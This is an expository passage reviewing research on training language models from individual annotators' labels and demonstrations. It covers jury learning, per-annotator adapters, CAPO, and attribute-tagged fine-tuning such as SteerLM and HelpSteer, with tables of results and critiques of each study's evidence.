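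A developer can also choose a panel. Two seats for annotators like the cautious one and one for someone like the forthcoming one would give an average refusal rate of 63%. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind for toxic comments in *Jury Learning*. They used a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their model combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator, and the annotator's self-reported groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation.

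The developer then describes who should sit in each seat of a jury, which usually has twelve. The system randomly draws annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the twelve ratings. It repeats this for 100 juries and returns the median of their averages, which limits the effect of an unusual draw or a few badly modelled jurors. The share of juries that reach the opposite verdict shows how much the result depends on which individuals were drawn. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury's composition that would reverse the decision.

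Gordon and colleagues measured how much annotator IDs improve predictions beyond demographic groups. A standard classifier missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their IDs as well reduced it to 0.61, so the groups alone account for less than a third of the improvement. The errors also became more even across groups, falling from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. This is good evidence that IDs capture differences that demographic labels miss. Labels that described behaviour, such as "strict" or "lenient", might have captured more than the demographic ones did.

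The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries matching the dataset's mix of annotators would have had, and on average they reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Some of those reversals may be due to the jury model's more accurate rating predictions rather than the choice of jurors. A comparison with juries that matched the dataset's original mix would have separated the two effects.

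Choosing people makes a value judgment explicit, but the judgment can still be a bad one. As Gordon and colleagues point out, a developer who selects racist jurors gets a racist model, and a company could use a jury to avoid taking a position of its own. An annotator ID also preserves the habits of someone who clicks "harmless" on everything as faithfully as those of someone who reads each comment, so the developer still has to find the spammers and leave them off the panel. Most of the datasets that Deng and colleagues used had quality checks, and several had already excluded people who failed them.

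Selecting one annotator works the same way for written answers as for labels, but using a panel doesn't, because twelve paragraphs can't be averaged like twelve ratings. A panel could still vote on whether to refuse, or choose among finished answers, while a model that imitates one person does the writing.

### Annotators with few labels

One objection is that a head for someone who labelled only a few examples will fit noise. Each head in the multi-task model has about 1,500 weights of its own, trained on only one person's labels. The problem is worse when the label is rare. In GoEmotions, annotators marked about 1.6% of comments as expressing fear, so someone who labelled 100 comments would have found one or two examples.

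The results of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues support this. Their ensemble, which shares nothing between annotators, did worse than majority-vote training on the Gab posts. On GoEmotions, where 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, the multi-task model scored 0.8 points lower than majority-vote training on average across six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, the two performed equally well. For annotators with too few labels, the researchers suggested using only the best-performing heads for the final prediction. They also proposed grouping similar annotators, but to save computation when there are thousands of them. *Beyond Majority Voting* tests one form of grouping, partly to address uneven numbers of labels.

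The method calculates how far each pair of annotators agrees beyond chance on the items both labelled, then subtracts this score from 1 to get a distance. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, uses these distances to group annotators who are close together. The number of groups equals the smallest number of labels on any item, which was three for nearly all the datasets. Each group's majority label becomes its label, and a further annotator breaks ties. Training then proceeds as before, with a model, output or head for each group instead of each person.

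Unlike grouping people by age or ethnicity, the method needs only anonymous IDs. In a set of social media posts in Nigerian Pidgin, one of the 11 annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Sorting the annotators into three groups gave 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 training labels. Grouping helps, but the smallest group still labelled only about 11% of the training posts.

The researchers applied grouping to 15 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, most of them in African languages. They scored every model by macro F1 (the mean F1 across labels), and the table gives the average over the datasets. Majority-vote training averaged 52.7.

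| Design | One per annotator | One per group |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| Multi-label | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| Multi-task | 57.2 | 64.1 |

In the multi-task design, group heads beat individual heads on 11 of the 15 datasets. Three sentiment datasets account for most of this advantage, so the averages make it look more general than it was. On the other 12 datasets, group heads led by about 1.5 points.

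The comparison with majority-vote training has a more serious weakness. The majority-vote models scored 23.5 on Nigerian Pidgin and 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese. A model that called every Nigerian Pidgin post negative would score about 24, and one that called every Mozambican Portuguese post neutral would score about 26.5, so the majority-vote models had probably learned to give the same answer for every post. Beating them shows that the grouped models trained properly, but not that groups are better than a working pooled model. For the English emotion data, the individual and majority-vote scores come from the earlier BERT experiments, while the grouped models used XLM-RoBERTa.

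*Beyond Majority Voting* also scores every model against the majority vote, so its results support grouping as a way to predict that vote when some annotators have few labels. They don't show whether a group's head predicts its own members better than individual heads do. Voting within each group also discards some of the differences between annotators that IDs were meant to keep.

Jury learning suggests that grouping isn't always necessary. Most of its annotators had rated only about 20 comments, yet adding their IDs produced most of the improvement. Its embeddings have 32 numbers per person, far fewer than the weights in a head, and the layers that interpret those numbers learn from everyone's ratings. A model can learn little from twenty ratings about how someone judges each topic, but it can roughly estimate how severe that person is overall. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in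 which just shifting the predicted toxicity by a fixed amount for each annotator made individual predictions far more accurate.

If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had shared the work equally, each would have written about 320 demonstrations. That is far more than 20 ratings, and each demonstration contains more information than a number from 0 to 4, but there is also much more to learn about how a person writes than about how they rate. Overall habits, such as length or readiness to refuse, should be the easiest to learn from so few examples.

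Grouping the contractors by agreement would be difficult because demonstration datasets rarely contain several answers to the same prompt. A developer could instead group them by measurable features of their writing, such as sentence length or how often they refuse. The developer would then have to decide which features matter, a decision that IDs were supposed to make unnecessary.

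## Training a model to write like one annotator

A model that imitates someone's writing has to reproduce how they express an answer as well as which answer they choose. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* reports the experiment closest to training on individual annotators' demonstrations, using short written explanations. It uses two datasets, each with decisions and written reasons from four annotators. One is VariErr NLI, a set of sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used to separate mistakes from real disagreement. In the other, annotators scored how closely two questions paraphrase each other on a scale from −5 to 5.

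### Whether each annotator has a stable manner

The VariErr annotators seem to write differently. One gives fairly long explanations that mention "the context" and "the statement", another often uses "could" and "maybe", and a third sometimes writes only "Irrelevant". To check that such habits weren't coincidences, the researchers measured how much of the variation in features such as length the annotators' identities accounted for, and compared this with the results of shuffling the identities among each item's explanations 5,000 times. Real identities accounted for 3.9% of the variation on average, and shuffled ones for 0.6%. For the paraphrase data, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%. The habits are real, but in VariErr they account for little of any single explanation.

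The researchers then trained classifiers to name the annotator from an embedding of the text's meaning. When the embedding covered the item, the label and the explanation, the classifier was right 42% of the time on new items, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of the embedding reflected what the item was about. The researchers therefore embedded the item separately, as q, and the annotator's label and explanation as r. With both vectors scaled to length 1, they calculated

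r − (r · q) q

Removing the part of r that points in the direction of q raised accuracy to about 57%. Averaging the resulting vectors over several explanations by the same person raised it much further.

| Explanations averaged | VariErr | Paraphrase data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 100% |

Averaging works because an annotator's habits recur while the content changes from item to item. Suppose each explanation's vector is h + c, where h is the annotator's habitual direction and c is the item's contribution. If the c's are independent and have no common direction, they partly cancel, and their average over m explanations shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With m = 50 it shrinks by a factor of about seven, so content that was five times as large as the habits in a single explanation would be only about 0.7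 times as large in the average.

The 96% figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers drew 160 test groups of 50 for each annotator from fewer than 250 explanations, so the groups overlap heavily. The embedding also includes the label, and an average over 50 labels shows how often someone chooses "neutral", which is not a writing habit. After the researchers removed the influence of length, punctuation and hedging words, recognition was 98% for groups of 20, but they did not remove the labels.

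Authors may be easier to recognise from longer and freer texts. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, trained classifiers to tell two professional translators of a novel from each other and from machine translation. Given a single paragraph, the classifiers were right 86% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Demonstrations range in length from an explanation to a paragraph, so their authors could be hard or easy to recognise.

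### Prompts, adapters and CAPO

In the main experiment of *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, the researchers tried to make two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, produce the label and explanation a particular annotator would give. Some versions relied only on the prompt, which contained 50 of the annotator's past responses, a profile the model had written from those responses, or both.

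Other versions used a separate adapter for each annotator. The researchers trained these with LoRA, a method that leaves a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction:

W + s · B · A

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and s is a fixed scale. For a 3,000 by 3,000 weight matrix and the inner width of 32 used here, training adjusts 192,000 numbers instead of 9 million. Ordinary SFT trained each adapter on 251 to 300 responses from one person.

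SFT on one person's responses never shows the adapter what makes that person different from the others. Cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), the researchers' own method, adds this comparison. It continues training each adapter on pairs of responses to the same item, z⁺ from the target annotator and z⁻ from someone else. Both are valid answers, and z⁻ is simply less typical of the target. Let r(z) be the increase in the natural logarithm of a response's probability since CAPO training began. The loss is

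−ln σ(β [r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)]), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β = 0.1

At the start, both r values are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Doubling the probability of z⁺ and halving that of z⁻ would lower the loss to 0.63. Doubling both would leave it unchanged, so the model can lower the loss only by learning what distinguishes the two annotators. The researchers paired VariErr responses only if they had the same label, and paraphrase responses only if their scores were within one point, to keep the model from learning mainly which annotator prefers which label.

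The outputs were evaluated in three ways. Label accuracy is the share of labels or scores that match the target annotator's. Group recognition is the average probability that a classifier trained on the human responses assigns to the target annotator when given an average of 20 outputs. The single-item judge, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, is given one output and all four annotators' real responses to the same item, and picks the response most similar to the output. Chance is 25% for the last two measures.

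| Data and model | Measure | Profile and 50 examples | Separate adapters | Separate adapters with CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr, Qwen3 | Label accuracy | 54.5% | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| | Group recognition | 49.4% | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| | Single-item judge | 28.2% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| VariErr, Llama 3.2 | Label accuracy | 41.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| | Group recognition | 26.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| | Single-item judge | 27.5% | 28.2% | 29.7% |
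| Paraphrase, Qwen3 | Label accuracy | 41.5% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| | Group recognition | 94.7% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| | Single-item judge | 51.0% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| Paraphrase, Llama 3.2 | Label accuracy | 27.3% | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| | Group recognition | 85.8% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| | Single-item judge | 37.0% | 51.2% | 53.0% |

Adapters made the largest difference on VariErr, where the annotators' habits are subtle. On the paraphrase data, Qwen3 learned the habits about as well from the prompt as from training. A profile without examples did worse, and Qwen3 reached 23.4% group recognition with it on VariErr. Much larger prompted models narrowed the gap, but the best reached only 72.5% on VariErr.

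CAPO added much less than the adapters did. When the researchers resampled the test items, CAPO's advantage over SFT in group-level imitation was fairly clear on the paraphrase data but uncertain on VariErr.

The judge's results on VariErr are the main reason for caution. Qwen3 scored 30.0% with SFT and 32.8% with CAPO, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With 400 outputs, the standard error is about 2 points, so the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Low scores are partly unavoidable, because the four annotators often cite the same evidence and even their real explanations are hard to attribute one at a time. But users normally read one answer at a time, so a style that is noticeable only over 20 answers may make little difference to them.

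Human evaluation was inconclusive. Two people read outputs for 50 VariErr items and marked whether each explanation made sense as the target annotator's. They accepted 45.5% and 46.0% of CAPO's explanations, and 43.5% and 45.5% of SFT's. The researchers report that both readers ranked CAPO first and prompting last, but the second reader accepted 45.0% of the prompted explanations, only one percentage point fewer than CAPO's.

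A model can also become too recognisable. When the researchers let CAPO pair responses with different labels, Llama 3.2's VariErr outputs became slightly easier to attribute than the annotators' own writing. They interpret such scores as a sign that the model exaggerates the annotators' markers rather than imitating them better. A developer who chose the cautious annotator for the medical question would want that person's judgment about risk rather than extra warnings.

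### One model with an ID, or separate adapters

Keeping a separate adapter for each of the four annotators is cumbersome, and the storage required grows with the number of annotators. When the researchers instead trained one adapter on everyone's responses and put the annotator's ID in the prompt, the outputs were much harder to attribute to individual annotators in three of the four settings.

| Data and model | Group recognition, shared | Group recognition, separate | Label accuracy, shared | Label accuracy, separate |
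|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr, Qwen3 | 31.2% | 84.5% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| VariErr, Llama 3.2 | 25.6% | 90.9% | 57.5% | 51.2% |
| Paraphrase, Qwen3 | 80.0% | 92.9% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Paraphrase, Llama 3.2 | 30.5% | 96.3% | 38.5% | 45.0% |

With Llama 3.2 on VariErr, the classifier could not link any of the shared adapter's output to the right annotator. Yet the shared adapter predicted each annotator's labels better than an adapter trained on that annotator alone. It had four times as much training data, which seems to have mattered more for predicting labels than specializing in one annotator. This is some evidence for pooling annotators' data, although with 400 predictions the gap could be partly due to chance.

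The researchers suggest that the ID had little effect because responses from four people all adjust the same weights, so the model learns an average style and uses the ID only weakly. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, because an ID that distinguishes four annotators can reduce the loss by at most 2 bits per response, and most of the early improvement comes from learning what all four have in common. A separate adapter doesn't have to learn to use an ID, because it is trained on only one person's responses.

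Lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation. Qwen3's shared adapter learned four styles well enough to reach 80% on the paraphrase data. Llama 3.2 reached only 30.5% on the same data, but without fine-tuning, it reached 87.1% when its prompt contained 50 of the annotator's responses. It could evidently write in all four styles, so the difficulty was probably in connecting the ID to the right one.

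The form of the ID may have made that connection harder. The IDs in the prompts, Annotator_0 to Annotator_3, differ only in one digit. The LoRA settings listed for the study adjust the attention and feed-forward layers but not the token embeddings. If the shared adapter used the same settings, it had to learn each annotator's style using the embeddings that the digits 0 to 3 already had from pretraining. IDs written as ordinary text also did poorly at predicting labels in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Repeating the shared-adapter experiment with a new, trainable token for each annotator would test this explanation.

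The evaluation could also have missed part of what the shared adapter learned. The models generated text at temperature 0, so an ID could shift their probabilities without changing the output. Comparing the loss on an annotator's real responses with the right ID and with a wrong one would reveal such shifts.

In earlier work on machine translation, one model did learn to use an ID. In *Towards Modeling the Style of Translators in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Hoang and Federico (2021) trained models on TED talks in four language pairs, each with ten translators. Each translator had their own token with a learned embedding. The researchers tried the token in both the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and the decoder, which writes the translation.

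To see whether a model used the token, they replaced it with a random translator's and measured the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. When the token was in the encoder, BLEU fell by between 0.1 and 1.0 points in every language pair. When the information went into the decoder, scores hardly changed, so the models weren't using it. The researchers found this surprising and didn't explain it. Chat models generally have no separate encoder, so the result doesn't indicate where to put the ID, but it does show that a model may not use an ID it is given.

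Wang and colleagues also trained a pooled model on all the translators' work without any token. Adding the token to the encoder raised BLEU by at most 0.4 points. For English to Spanish, a classifier identified the right translator for 34.5% of the pooled model's outputs, 36.5% of the best conditioned model's outputs and 42% of the translators' own work, so the token closed about a quarter of the gap between the pooled model and the translators.

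The pooled model scored well above the 10% expected by chance, perhaps because each translator had worked on different talks. The test sentences came from the same talks as the training sentences, so their subject matter could reveal the translator. Some of what the model learned from the token may also have been subject matter.

The model also learned the manner of one translator into French. With that person's token, it translated the whole test set more tersely, as that person did in the training data. BLEU fell to 43.5, compared with 46.9 to 48.1 for the other nine tokens. However, three professional translators rated these translations 4.86 out of 6 on average, almost the same as the 4.87 they gave translations made with a more typical translator's token. A shared model can evidently learn a distinctive person's manner without losing quality, given tens of thousands of training sentences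 instead of about a thousand explanations.

### From authors to demonstrations

Before CAPO, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained one LoRA adapter on Llama-2-7B for each of ten authors from Project Gutenberg, including Jane Austen and Virginia Woolf. *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* describes the method, called StyleTunedLM. A classifier attributed 88% of the adapters' passages to the intended author, compared with 69% when the prompt contained five excerpts by the author and 26% when a chat version of the model received only the author's name. Ten excerpts did no better than five. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested up to 20 excerpts, also reports that style imitation peaked at five.

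The adapters needed a fair amount of text. The classifier was right 88% of the time with all 80,000 training tokens, 81% with 56,000, 44% with 28,000, and 11% with 4,000, which is about the same as guessing. An equal share of the InstructGPT demonstrations would be about 12,000 tokens per contractor, near the bottom of that range. But Liu and colleagues always made three passes through the data, so adapters trained on less text also got fewer updates. The VariErr adapters learned recognisable habits from fewer than 300 short explanations, though the classifier had only four people to tell apart and saw 20 outputs at once.

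Author adapters also learn content. An adapter trained on P. G. Wodehouse drew half the names it produced from its training books. Excluding people's names from the training loss reduced this to 23%. The same change lowered classifier accuracy from 100% to 90% for Wodehouse and from 100% to 76% for Austen, so the classifier may have been recognising some of Austen's characters rather than her prose. An adapter for the nurse would similarly learn medicine along with her manner, and a developer who used it to answer a legal question in her bedside tone might get medical advice. The study of VariErr and paraphrase explanations mostly avoids this problem because its four annotators worked on the same items.

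People can notice the effect of author-specific training even in single passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of an author with imitations by writers from leading creative writing programs. Readers with the same writing background judged which excerpt was closer to the author's style. They chose the excerpt from a prompted model about 29% of the time (a figure implied by the reported odds ratio) and the excerpt from ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's complete works 74% of the time.

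The amount of text didn't predict success there, but judging by the fine-tuning fees, training covered roughly one to eleven million tokens per author, counting any repeats. Prize-winning novelists also have far more distinctive voices than contractors following a style guide. The 74% is therefore probably close to the best case for imitating one person. For short, routine answers, a developer could expect something closer to the VariErr judge's 30%.

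We found no study that trains a chat assistant on demonstrations tagged with their writer's identity and compares it with a model trained on the pooled demonstrations without tags, although one may exist. According to *REALM*, most pipelines discard annotator identity before training, so developers may rarely have the data for this comparison.

Besides the translation experiment, the closest comparison is in *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control* (Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), which used 106,148 blog posts and reviews by 251 authors. The researchers fine-tuned small models on all the texts together, with and without a prefix describing the author's average style. The prefix covers about 50 features, each assigned to one of up to ten bands, so it comes close to identifying the author. It improved stylistic control in models with 70 million and 1 billion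 parameters. However, the researchers measured success mainly with the features in the prefix, and judged quality only by the pattern of grammatical errors.

A direct test on demonstrations would assign prompts to annotators at random, so that the topic doesn't reveal who wrote the answer. It would then train three setups on the same answers: a pooled adapter, a shared adapter with a learned token for each person, and a separate adapter for each person. The study of VariErr and paraphrase explanations doesn't report a pooled adapter. Without one, there is no way to tell whether the tokens helped a shared adapter whose output doesn't depend on them, or whether separate adapters are less correct because each is trained on only one person's answers.

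## The case for naming the difference: tags for tone, length and complexity

Someone who wants a short answer usually doesn't care which annotator would have written it. A tag such as "short" or "formal" names the property itself, so unlike "Annotator 7", it means something to the person who sets it.

Tags also give the model more examples of each style than annotator IDs do. If half of InstructGPT's demonstrations were short, a "short" tag would mark more than 6,000 of them, whereas a contractor's ID would mark only about 320 if the work were split equally. Tags also capture differences within one person's work, such as a short answer from someone who usually writes long ones.

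In principle, tags can also separate habits that an annotator's adapter learns together, so a developer could request the nurse's warm tone in an answer to a legal question without also getting her medical content.

Tagging text for style is older than chat models. A translator into German has to choose between the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie*, although English has only "you". *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) added a token to English training sentences to mark which form the German translation used. Users could then set the token to choose the form. CTRL, a 2019 language model from Salesforce, applied the idea to general text. According to Castillo and colleagues, its control codes came from information already attached to the text, such as its web address or Reddit forum. Such a code identifies a source,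 so, like an annotator ID, it mixes topic with style.

### Attribute-conditioned SFT

Chat answers have many properties at once, and few datasets record them. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained a model to fill in the missing scores. The method has four main steps:

1. Train a predictor that reads a prompt and an answer and estimates the answer's score for each attribute.
2. Run the predictor on every answer in the training data, including answers that nobody has scored.
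3. Fine-tune a language model to produce each answer from the prompt and the predicted scores.
4. When using the model, set the scores to the values wanted.

The third step uses the ordinary SFT loss, with the scores added to the context.

The scores used to train the predictor came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Dong and colleagues chose seven of its attributes, including quality, humor and toxicity, and converted each to a whole number from 0 to 9. Seven scores can carry at most 7 × log₂ 10, or about 23 bits, compared with 5.3 bits for the identity of one annotator out of 40. In practice the seven scores carry less than this maximum, because the attributes overlap and volunteers use some scores far more than others.

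The researchers used predicted scores even for answers that people had already scored, because some annotators give full marks less readily than others. The predictor isn't given the annotators' identities, so its score for an answer doesn't depend on whether a strict or a lenient person rated it. The method thus pools the annotators' judgments to distinguish between answers. When GPT-4 compared the resulting chat models with ChatGPT 3.5, switching from human to predicted scores raised the models' total score from 98.1% of ChatGPT's to 102.7%.

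Later versions use scores from 0 to 4 and nine attributes. In the format of NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for developers, a training example with a short, simple answer could look like this, apart from the special tokens that separate its parts:

> What is gravity? quality:4,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:0,verbosity:0 Gravity is the force that pulls everything towards each other.

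Only the answer counts toward the loss, so the model learns to fit its answers to the scores but not to produce the scores themselves. A developer who wants a longer explanation would send the trained model the same question with a higher number after "verbosity".

The original method had one more stage. The model wrote new answers at the highest quality setting, and the predictor scored them. The model then trained on these answers, labelled with the predictor's scores instead of the requested ones. This stage raised the total by only 0.5 points.

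### What the scores add to the same demonstrations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran the most useful test of these labels in *HelpSteer*, for which they first collected better scores. A 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model wrote four answers to each prompt, and about 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 scored answers remained.

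The guidelines describe every level. An answer has complexity 0 if children can understand it, and 4 if it uses the professional language of an expert. The verbosity score depends on how much detail the question requires, so two answers of the same length can get different scores.

The researchers used these answers only to train the predictor. They trained the chat model, Llama 2 70B, on Open Assistant's crowd-written answers, both with and without scores. This is close to a direct comparison between pooled and conditioned demonstrations, and no such comparison seems to exist for annotator IDs. At inference, they requested scores of 4 for quality and all five HelpSteer attributes, and 0 for toxicity, humor and creativity.

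| Scores used in fine-tuning | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading grade | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| All except correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| All except complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| All except verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |
| Only the four from Open Assistant | 6.90 | 0.539 | 6.14 | 7.95 | 825 |
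| None | 6.29 | 0.493 | 8.20 | 7.85 | 604 |

MT Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model assigns to true answers on questions that invite common mistakes. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, here Llama 2 13B, predicts the text. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to an average loss of three bits per token. Reading grade estimates the US school year needed to understand the text.

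Conditioning on scores raised the MT Bench result by 1.25 points. About half of that gain came from Open Assistant's four attributes alone, and of those only quality directly separates good answers from bad ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for marking quality than for marking style. Volunteers wrote answers of very uneven quality, and the model without scores had to imitate all of them, whereas a developer could set the model with scores to imitate the best. Removing attributes one at a time suggests that complexity and verbosity contribute something, but differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret with only 80 questions.

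The answers also became twice as long, and Dong and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with Llama 3 70B and included AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts its win rate for length. They also tried a second set of training conversations, about 93% of which came from language models.

| Training answers | Measure | Without scores | With scores |
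|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant (volunteers) | MT Bench | 6.75 | 7.44 |
| | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| Daring Anteater (mostly language models) | MT Bench | 7.96 | 8.17 |
| | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 32.9% | 31.1% |

After the adjustment for length, the gain remained with the volunteers' answers but nearly disappeared with the others, where the drop of 1.8 points on AlpacaEval is within the margin of error. The researchers point out that the volunteers' answers vary widely in quality, while the others are mostly good. Answers from screened contractors who follow a style guide probably fall in between, so a developer should expect a smaller gain from quality scores than HelpSteer found.

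Discarding poor answers is a simpler way to handle uneven quality than tagging them. Guanaco 65B, trained only on the top-rated Open Assistant answers, reached 102.4% of ChatGPT 3.5's total in the SteerLM evaluation, while SteerLM reached 104.2%. The two started from different base models, so the small difference is weak evidence about the methods. But discarding can't replace a tag for length, because a developer who offers both short and long answers has to keep both in the training data.

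Twelve volunteers also preferred the HelpSteer model's answers to those of Llama 2 70B Chat 57.5% of the time, and to those of a model trained by reinforcement learning on public preference data 62.9% of the time. They never saw answers from the model without scores, so this evaluation shows that the complete system was good but not how much the scores contributed.

### How far a setting moves an answer

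For style, what matters is whether the output changes when someone changes a setting. In HelpSteer, turning up verbosity raised the mean length from 422 characters to 1,125, which is a factor of 2.7. Complexity had a much weaker effect, raising the reading grade from 8.49 to 9.10. The grade comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

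A rise of 0.61 is equivalent to adding about 1.6 words to each sentence, which most readers wouldn't notice, but the annotators' scale runs from language for children to language for experts. The formula probably misses part of the change. The model described gravity as a pulling force at low complexity and as the curvature of spacetime at high complexity. The second description requires far more knowledge than its syllable count indicates.

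Raising the toxicity setting also made replies more toxic, but only slightly. Dong and colleagues gave SteerLM 100 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and an automatic classifier rated the replies from 0 to 1. The average was 0.063 at setting 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. The settings thus order replies by average toxicity, but a user who chooses 9 shouldn't expect an extreme answer.

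SteerLM's humor setting worked less smoothly. When prompted for a joke, the model produced one at setting 9 but replied "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or below. That reply is false, since the same model produces a joke at 9. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, added a playful remark at 6, and gave a flirtatious line about spending the day with the user at 9. These are only two prompts, but in both the setting changed the content of the answer as well as its tone.

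Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a 3 for complexity. Software can instead measure a property directly. *Multi-Objective Linguistic Control of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Chen and Zhou, 2024) does this with 14 features, including the numbers of words, nouns and verbs, the variety of vocabulary and a measure of reading ease. Its method, MCTune, calculates these features for each existing answer and adds some of them to the prompt, so it needs no annotators or new answers.

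Each training example carries between one and five features chosen at random, because a user would rarely want to specify all 14. One example asks the model to put five words in order and includes these tags:

> [t_word: 6] [n_noun: 1] [fkre: 102.05]

The three tags are, in order, the number of words, the number of nouns and the reading ease. The correct answer, "The brown fox jumped quickly", has five words, but the first tag is six, presumably because the software counted the full stop. Measured tags are consistent, but what the software measures may differ slightly from what a tag's name suggests.

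The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 45,000 answers by GPT-4 and, separately, on 40,000 by ChatGPT. They then requested particular feature values and measured how far the output was from them. MCTune came closer to the requested values than the same model fine-tuned without tags, and closer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both comparison models received the same tags and descriptions in the prompt, but neither had been trained on them.

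The requested values were always close to those of a real answer to the same question. At the hardest level, they typically differed by 0.3 standard deviations, or about 30 words if the standard deviation of answer length is 100 words. The test shows that the model can make fine adjustments to an answer of suitable length, but it is weaker evidence that the model can turn a 250-word answer into a 50-word one.

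### When one setting moves another

Tags are supposed to separate habits that occur together, but the properties of answers also tend to occur together. The table shows how strongly each HelpSteer attribute correlates with helpfulness, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column gives the annotators' agreement beyond chance in HelpSteer2.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
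|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the model has few examples from which to learn the effect of correctness separately. This does little harm, because hardly anyone wants a helpful answer that is wrong. The overlap between helpfulness and verbosity matters more, because many people want helpful answers that are short. In HelpSteer, an answer that scored one point higher for helpfulness scored 0.24 points higher for verbosity on average. A model trained on such data can learn to write longer answers when asked for helpful ones.

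The removal experiment suggests that a separate verbosity score only partly stops the model from attributing length to helpfulness. Adding all nine scores lengthened the answers by 589 characters. Without the verbosity score, the answers were still 417 characters longer than those of the model with no scores, so the other eight scores can account for about 70% of the increase.

The complexity results support the same conclusion. The highest reading grade in the steering test was 9.10, but the same model averaged 8.66 in the main evaluation, where complexity was also at its maximum. Something else, probably another setting, must have changed the reading grade by about 0.4, two-thirds of the range the complexity setting covered.

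Better data can weaken some of these correlations. In HelpSteer2, whose answers came from a wider range of models and were about three times as long, one extra point of helpfulness went with only 0.04 extra points of verbosity. The researchers infer that length influenced their annotators less. A developer could go further by collecting short and long answers of equal quality to the same prompts. Some constraints would remain with any data. For example, an answer can't contain more unique words than total words, so Nguyen and colleagues had to exclude requests for this from their tests.

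The agreement column shows that annotators agreed well about helpfulness and correctness but much less about coherence, complexity and verbosity, so the tags for manner have the least settled meanings. Agreement on complexity began at 0.29 and rose as the researchers clarified the guidelines. Some of the rise came from selection, though, because they kept only the three annotators who agreed most on each answer and excluded about half of all annotations. A user who sets complexity to 3 is therefore relying on a definition that trained annotators didn't fully share.

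### Making the model follow the requested scores

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge in *HelpSteer2* that the original method does not explicitly enforce the requested scores. Training teaches the model to predict an existing answer from its scores, but doesn't check whether the answers it later writes would receive the scores requested. With only one answer per prompt, the model also never sees the same question answered both briefly and at length.

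Their correction, SteerLM 2.0, starts from Bayes' rule. If the predictor is accurate, the ideal model gives answer y to prompt x, with requested scores v, a probability of

P(y | x, v) ∝ P(v | x, y) · P(y | x)

The first factor is the probability that the predictor would give the answer the requested scores. The second is the probability that an ordinary SFT model would write it. An answer is therefore a good match if it deserves those scores and is a natural response to the question.

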